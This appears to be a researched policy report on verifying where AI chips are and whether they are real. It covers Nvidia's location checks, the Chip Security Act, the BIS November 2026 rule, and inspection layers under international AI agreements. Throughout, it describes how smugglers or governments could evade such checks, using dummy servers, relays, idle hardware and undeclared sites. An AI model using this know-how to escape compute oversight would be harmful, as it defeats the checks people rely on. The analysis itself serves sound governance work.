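Nvidia announced the requirement without giving a start date or explaining how it would establish location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A relay could probably fool an audit that looks up IP addresses, but it can't fool one that measures response times from landmarks near Nvidia's customers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to them.

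The requirement might well have missed the New York scheme. Company-1 allegedly ordered servers as though for its own use, so it might not have counted as a neocloud. Any location Fleet Intelligence gave for the Hopper GPUs in that case would have relied on unsigned data, and servers in boxes would have sent it no data. The visits after delivery could have exposed the dummies if Nvidia's people had opened some of them.

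### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a House version the same month. Cotton's bill would have required a location verification mechanism on every restricted AI chip before export, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

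The wording has since become broader. A 2025 text filed with the US House of Representatives still required a mechanism "that permits location verification". In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a new version as an addition to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, asks instead for a mechanism that enables "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". It lists several that would count:

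| Mechanism | What it could have shown about the warehouses in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Regular audits or inventories at the approved site | Little, if the auditor only counted labels |
| Regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for | Nothing, unless Company-1 qualified to make one, and then only what it chose to state |
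| A response-time check through a trusted landmark | No answer from dummies, or from genuine servers in boxes |
| Any other mechanism that Commerce finds convincing | It depends on the mechanism; switching on a random sample would have exposed the dummies |

The text calls the statements in the second row "attestations", but they are a company's assurances and are unrelated to a chip's signed response.

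Accepting audits makes some sense, because they can cover servers in storage and location checks can't. But the text sets no minimum for what an auditor must do, so an audit like the one in August 2025 might satisfy it. Commerce could prevent this in its regulations by requiring auditors to open and switch on a random sample of the servers.

Commerce would have 210 days after the Act became law to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to finish them. It could then require companies to report chips that fail a check, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. The Act would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, much like the registry that CNAS proposed. The location-check requirement would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it presumably wouldn't reach most servers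 that are already overseas.

Commerce could waive any of these requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American companies and conflicted with national security, among other conditions. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support its reasons.

The Senate's defence bill included the Act by November 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the Act in the final bill. The sources said the Act had changed very little. Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the Act still allows a choice between the two.

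Congress still had to pass the defence bill. It has done so every year for half a century, so the Act is likely but not certain to become law. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got another chip bill removed from that year's defence bill.

### The arguments over feasibility and back doors

The Act's sponsors argue that the technology exists. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable.

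Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the company's chips, but never put this in writing. His account comes from MIT Technology Review and appears in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Foster isn't a neutral witness, and Nvidia's own software is better evidence that location checks are feasible, at least for GPUs from Blackwell onwards. CSET concluded in September that having chips signal their location was also the cheapest of the options in the bill.

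Nvidia also objected on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and no back doors, which are hidden ways around its protections. It said hackers would exploit either one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against kill switches, but the bill didn't require any. A response-time check needs a signed answer and a clock, and neither gives the verifier control of the chip.

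The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the legislation "explicitly forbids" such features. The June text says only that nothing in it may be construed to direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip working outside a set area) or hardware changes for location checks. This does not forbid Commerce from requiring them, and the text leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

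In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators examined whether Nvidia's H20, a GPU the company sold in China, had a back door, according to OECD's *China Faces AI Chip Security Risks Amid Nvidia Export Controversy* (2025). Nvidia denied that it did. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts told Reuters a chip's location can be checked without compromising its security.

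Some of the worry is still reasonable, because any program that reports on a server can have flaws. Lava found a serious bug in the monitoring tool that exposed the 32 B300s. The bug let outsiders crash the monitoring, and Nvidia has since fixed it. A program that sends only signed answers would give attackers less to exploit than one that also collects usage figures.

Critics can also point to a proposal Foster has said he will make next year, which would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. A chip that stops working without a valid licence comes close to having a kill switch. The proposal isn't part of the Chip Security Act, which would let the government learn where a diverted chip is but not turn it off. But a foreign buyer deciding between American and Chinese chips may reasonably consider both the Act and the proposal.

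In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry group ITI objected that one version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting what customers run on their chips. That would be far more intrusive than a location check. The June 2026 text does not contain the phrase.

### What the November 2026 rule adds

In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS issued an interim rule that requires licences for five more countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, and for data centres that provide too much computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers.

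Suppliers now have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

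However, the checks mostly produce documents, and a false customer list would be no harder to make than the false leases alleged in the New York case. The questions might still have helped, because in August 2025 Company-1 would have had to explain who was using 2,107 servers that were all in boxes, though it could have answered that it planned to use them itself.

According to National Law Review, the monthly reports that replace a licence for American-headquartered end users must give the parties and their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the product and its performance, the quantity and the date. That list doesn't include serial numbers or GPU identities, so an inspector could use the reports to learn how many servers should be at a site, but not which ones. Company-1's purchases would have required such reports only if it had an American parent, and its supplier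 would have filed them.

The rule also ends the Validated End User authorisation for data centres. That authorisation required inventory logs, which gave inspectors something to check, although they didn't prove that a server was real.

According to the law firms' summaries, the rule's standard requirements do not include physical or cryptographic proof that a server is genuine or has stayed where it was delivered. The licence requirement could still have made a large difference if Company-1 was in one of the listed countries, because BIS would have reviewed its orders before the servers left. BIS could have refused the orders or required visits as a condition of approval, but the visits would have exposed the dummies only if BIS had specified what the visitor must test. BIS considers applications for the five countries case by case, so it could add such a condition to the largest orders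 without writing another rule.

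## Inspections under an agreement between states

BIS can stop shipments to a buyer who turns inspectors away, but it has far less leverage over a government that controls the data centre, its staff and perhaps the company that designs the chips. Researchers have proposed ways for rival states to check each other's AI hardware under an agreement to limit how they develop or use AI. The proposals combine many kinds of evidence, such as electricity use and interviews with staff, so that a government would have to fake all of them consistently. Most of the equipment still needs development, and no agreement in force appears to provide for inspections of this kind.

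### What changes when the adversary is a government

A government can often order a bank or an electricity company to change its records, which smugglers who stage a warehouse with fake servers can't do. The kind of loan filing that led Bloomberg to the rack in Shanghai is therefore weaker evidence if one government can give orders to everyone who keeps such files. Remote attestation has a similar weakness because it relies on keys that the chipmaker installs. An American inspector would have little reason to trust a Chinese chipmaker's keys, and a Chinese inspector might not trust Nvidia's.

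A buyer that has diverted servers wants to appear to have more hardware than it has, while a state that has agreed to limit its computing usually wants to appear to have less. Dummy servers help such a state only if the other side knows how many chips it should have. If the state moves 1,000 registered servers to a secret site, dummies could fill the gap at the declared one. If the servers were never registered, the state can run them in secret while every declared machine is genuine. Inspectors therefore have to check declared sites for dummies and also look for real servers at undeclared sites.

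An agreement would also give inspectors a right to enter, whereas a company auditor or a BIS officer has to ask permission. The agreement could count a refusal as a violation in itself.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND, propose six largely independent layers of verification:

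1. Security features inside AI chips log what the chips run.
2. Network taps, devices attached to the cables, record data that the chips exchange.
3. Sensors measure physical signs of activity, mainly electricity use.
4. Whistleblower programmes let staff report violations safely.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Each state's intelligence agencies look for evidence by themselves.

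The paper covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Each layer is meant to be able to catch a violation by itself, so some layers include more than their names suggest. For example, the sensor layer also includes re-running parts of the declared work and tracking chips from the factory, because a power meter can't do either.

If three independent layers each have a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, together they have an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³). But a sensible cheat will look for the weakest point. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites and 20 percent at undeclared ones, the cheat will build an undeclared site and face a 20 percent chance of being caught. It is also harder to keep the layers independent when the cheat is a government, which may control both the technicians who maintain the sensors and the employees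 whom inspectors interview.

### Electricity and cooling

Take a state that declares 1,000 eight-GPU servers, each rated at ten kilowatts. If all of them run at full load, they should draw 1,000 × 10 kW, or 10 megawatts, before cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a similar rate, about 10 megawatts for 10,000 GPUs of the H100's power. An inspector reads the meter and finds only 6 megawatts. Assuming that an idle server draws two kilowatts, at least three situations fit the reading:

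| What is at the site | Calculation | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 600 busy servers and 400 dummies that draw nothing | 600 × 10 kW | 6 MW |
| 500 busy servers and 500 idle ones | 500 × 10 kW + 500 × 2 kW | 6 MW |
| 1,000 servers, all partly busy | 1,000 × 6 kW | 6 MW |

If 1,000 servers should draw 10 megawatts at full load, a reading of 6 shows only that some were fake or running below full load. Data centres have ordinary reasons for leaving machines idle, such as a cancelled contract or a network fault. The inspector can ask the operator to run everything at full load for an hour. If 400 of the servers are dummies that draw no power, the load will stay at 6 megawatts. A rise to 10 would not prove that the servers are real, because dummies fitted with electric heaters could also draw that power, so the inspector still has to test whether the machines compute.

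The meter is better at setting an upper limit. A site that draws 10 megawatts can't be running 1,300 of these servers at full load, though it could run 300 undeclared servers while others are idle. The limit also depends on metering all the power, and Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

Inspectors can check the electricity meter against the cooling system, because nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat. Water that warms by 10°C as it passes through the cooling system must flow at about 240 litres per second to remove 10 megawatts of heat. If the meter shows 10 megawatts but the pumps move 310 litres per second with the same warming, the water is removing about 13 megawatts. The extra three megawatts could come from an undeclared generator, although part of it may be heat from the pumps and lights.

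Even an accurate meter doesn't show how much useful calculation the GPUs did. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use anything from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software. One of their methods compares the hours for which GPUs were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

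In a 30-day month, 8,000 GPUs can run for 5.76 million GPU-hours. Suppose each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour, and the state declares a training run of 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the inspector assumes 50 percent utilisation, the run accounts for about 2.9 million GPU-hours, half the total. The state may have used the rest for something secret, or its software may have been half as efficient as assumed.

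Baker and colleagues suggest assuming good efficiency and giving honest operators technical help to reach it. That would reduce false alarms, but the United States and China would probably be reluctant to help each other train models faster. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest payment as a partial solution.

A more detailed power record could help, since different kinds of work draw power in different patterns, but this is still a research topic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current supplied to the GPU, which requires a much more intrusive sensor than a meter for the building.

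### Network traffic and timed workloads

GPUs that train one large model together exchange data constantly, so a network tap could expose dummies by showing that hundreds of supposedly busy servers were exchanging none. The tap could also show that real servers were doing something other than the declared work, which is the main use Baker and colleagues have in mind.

Taps between servers can't record data that eight GPUs exchange inside one case. According to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the cluster's most advanced and closely guarded hardware to record all of it. The inspector also needs the traffic unencrypted, or a key to decrypt it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway with network taps that records a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the design is still schematic.

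Inspectors can test whether the declared work happened by re-running random parts of it on computers they trust and comparing the results. Matching results give little evidence of where the work took place, because a state could do the calculation at a secret site and claim that the declared servers had done it.

An inspector can use a timed workload to find out how much computing power is in the building. For the site with 1,000 declared servers, the inspector brings a task that needs 8,000 GPU-hours, enough to occupy all 8,000 GPUs for one hour. If 400 of the servers are dummies, the remaining 4,800 GPUs need at least an hour and 40 minutes. As with a test of one server, the inspector should disconnect the site from outside networks. The inspector should also generate the data on arrival, so that no one can prepare the answer in advance, and check random parts of the answer, which makes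 it hard to skip some of the work.

A fast, correct answer to a timed workload sets a lower limit on the computing power at the site, and the power meter sets an upper limit on the hardware that is running. Neither check depends on labels or the chipmaker's keys. But a timed workload doesn't show how many machines are present, because fewer, newer GPUs could do the same work. It is also poor at detecting a small number of missing GPUs. If 5 percent are missing, a 60-minute task takes about 63 minutes, and the operator can blame a slow network.

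Timed work takes up the whole site for an hour and interrupts service to its customers. An operator could reasonably ask inspectors to test one section at a time, but the inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody moved real servers between sections.

### Servers that have to stay off

A strict agreement might require states to switch off much of their hardware. In 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposed a treaty to halt the development of dangerous AI capabilities until it can continue safely (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, states would bring their chips together in monitored facilities. If inspectors couldn't confirm that the chips were doing only permitted work,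 operators would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

A power meter can reliably confirm that a room full of servers is off, because no permitted computing could account for a high reading. But dummy servers would give the same reading as real ones that are switched off. A state could move the real servers to a secret site, leave replicas in the monitored room and appear to comply. Network taps and timed workloads would not detect the swap either.

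Super Micro's auditor had the same problem with boxed servers. Inspectors would have to open and test the servers before shutdown, then use seals and cameras to make sure nobody replaced them. MIRI's researchers argue that physical access can often make up for verification technology that doesn't exist yet, as it could here. But the inspectors would have to be allowed to handle the machines, because a guided tour of switched-off servers would prove very little.

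*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI. The top level combines short-notice visits, attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. The scheme's designers say its highest levels are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

### Finding an undeclared site

States can use satellites to look for a secret data centre without the host's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups such methods separately from those that need access or special rules for hardware. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-class GPUs may fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but it needs a large cooling plant, which buildings of that size rarely have.

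The clue weakens quickly as sites get smaller. The cooling equipment for 1,000 GPUs looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 GPUs fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can find relies on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

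Electricity records have similar limits. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide range from 335 to 1,325, and cryptocurrency mines, factories and large hospitals also draw a lot of power around the clock. A steady 10-megawatt load in the records is a reason to look more closely, but a government could tell the electricity company to hide it.

Inspectors can also track chips from the factory onwards, as Shavit proposed. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips until they are destroyed. A state that moves listed chips to a secret site then has to explain why they are missing or replace them with dummies, which inspectors can detect only with a physical test.

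AI chip production is concentrated enough to make this plausible. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country couldn't secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. A country might still misreport what a known factory produces, so inspectors would need access to factories too.

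Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but located the facilities for only 15 percent of them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If chips are actively concealed, they can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-class GPUs. Megaspeed's imports, roughly 74,000 GPUs at the assumed price, would fall in the upper part of that range.

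How small a site matters depends on the agreement. Baker and colleagues want to catch the use of thousands of chips, while the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would monitor groups as small as 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. The smallest site that satellites find reliably is about 600 times larger, so a treaty with such a low threshold has to rely mainly on chip tracking and on people who know where the servers are.

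### People who know

Building a secret data centre takes engineers, electricians, guards and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A government that plans to cheat will therefore keep the group small and choose loyal people, whose chances of reporting it may be far below 1 percent.

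A telephone hotline would be little use to employees whose government monitors the telephones, so Baker and colleagues propose that relevant staff regularly visit a building that the inspectors control. All visits would last the same time so that whistleblowers didn't stand out. Employees could check their employer's declarations about their own work and report anything false. Rewards and asylum might encourage them, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these incentives would always overcome a government's efforts to keep staff loyal and separate.

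Interviews work in the same setting, but interviewees can also reveal things by accident. Two technicians who supposedly maintain the same servers should give similar accounts of when the machines last broke down. If one describes repairs and the other says the servers have never been on, inspectors have a good reason to open a few of the servers. One inconsistency isn't proof that the servers are fake, because interviewees may misremember.

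The table compares how well the checks deal with the two deceptions.

| Check | False hardware at a declared site | Real hardware at an undeclared site | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and testing servers | Strong | Only after something else has found the site | Usable now |
| Security features in chips | Strong if inspectors trust the keys | Only if chips refuse to run without approval | Some exist, but their security is doubtful |
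| Network taps | Useful while servers run | None | Needs development |
| Power and cooling sensors | Partial, because real servers may be idle | Utility records may suggest a large site | Meters exist, but the detailed analysis needs work |
| Timed workloads | Useful while servers run | None | Simple versions need only ordinary software |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Shows what should be there | Shows what is missing | Possible for new chips, hard for old ones |
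| Satellite images | None | Good for large sites that nobody has disguised | In use now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Good if somebody talks | Good if somebody talks | Usable with little preparation |
| Intelligence agencies | Uncertain | Possibly strong | In use now |

### How long the equipment would take

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. They don't give a date by which states could rely on the technical layers. They recommend building pilots, letting world-class hackers attack them, and only then manufacturing devices in quantity.

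In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think engineers might design, build and install external devices after only several months of focused effort. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. They judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious work.

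The estimate of several months looks optimistic. The same report says that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing network devices on a large scale. Eleven months later, the *Fingerprinting* paper still contained only a schematic design, although no government had made the effort that the estimate assumed. The five-year figure seems easier to defend.

The reports also disagree about how much to rely on whistleblowers and interviews. Baker and colleagues treat them as full layers of verification, while the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues considers personnel checks too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves. The Oxford position seems more prudent when a government can threaten employees' families. The two reports agree on most other points, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share an author, Miles Brundage. Aaron Scher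 of MIRI also contributed to the Oxford report.

### Objections and replies

Secrecy is probably the hardest objection. A state that lets a rival's equipment into its data centres could lose its AI models, its code or military information. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard:

1. Equipment in the inspected state's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it.
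2. The state later sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment and run the inspectors' tests.
4. Only the results leave the building.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that tools of this kind could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. But a data centre holding both rivals' most valuable data would be a very attractive target, and the two sides would have to agree on every lock and cable. Checking whether servers are real requires much less, because opening a case or timing a task with the inspector's own data doesn't reveal the state's models. An agreement could therefore begin with those checks.

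Both sides would also distrust the equipment. The host might fear that a sensor contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors might fear that the host has altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest simple designs that both sides approve. The host would take apart a random sample of the devices, and the inspectors would use tamper-evident cases for the rest. This works better for a power sensor than for an AI chip. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, while a sensor can use older chips that both sides could make together.

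Cost depends heavily on the method. Giving every data-centre GPU its own sensor would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Replacing GPUs that have insecure features would cost far more. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million new H100s at $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are cheap by comparison, which is another reason to start them early.

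Some checks could give governments too much power. Chips that refuse to run without approval would help against undeclared sites, but whoever controls the approvals could shut down a rival's economy or a domestic critic's company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone blocks a chip, and limiting verification to very large uses of computing. They also decline to recommend work on better lie detectors, because governments could easily abuse them.

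Inspectors will sometimes suspect an honest state, as the 6-megawatt reading shows. The RAND paper proposes a gradual response that starts with a request for clarification and can escalate to a focused investigation, then to a temporary shutdown of the computers in question. An agreement should probably settle these steps in advance, since rivals are unlikely to design a fair procedure once one has accused the other.

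As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so a dangerous project may eventually fit in a building too small to identify from satellite images. Baker and colleagues accept this and see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while societies prepare for others to catch up. MIRI's researchers have also begun to study restrictions on algorithm research, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), but inspecting servers can do little to verify those restrictions.

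### Agreements in force

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but the published terms don't mention inspections. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet operating in mid-November. Even a working channel would carry only what each government chose to tell the other.

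The accord in VOA's headline is a declaration by the United States and nine partners, including Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China isn't a party, and VOA's account mentions no right to inspect data centres.

Inspections between the United States and China may be a long way off. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary on the September summit, Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. They point out that American and Chinese AI companies don't yet give their own governments the information that an incident channel would need. The main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, which would leave little for inspecting another country's data centres.

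Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test verification methods that a broader AI agreement might later need. BIS could require a large buyer to allow power measurements or timed workloads at its data centre as a condition of a licence. These trials would show how often honest operators fail the tests, which states would need to know before accusing each other of cheating.
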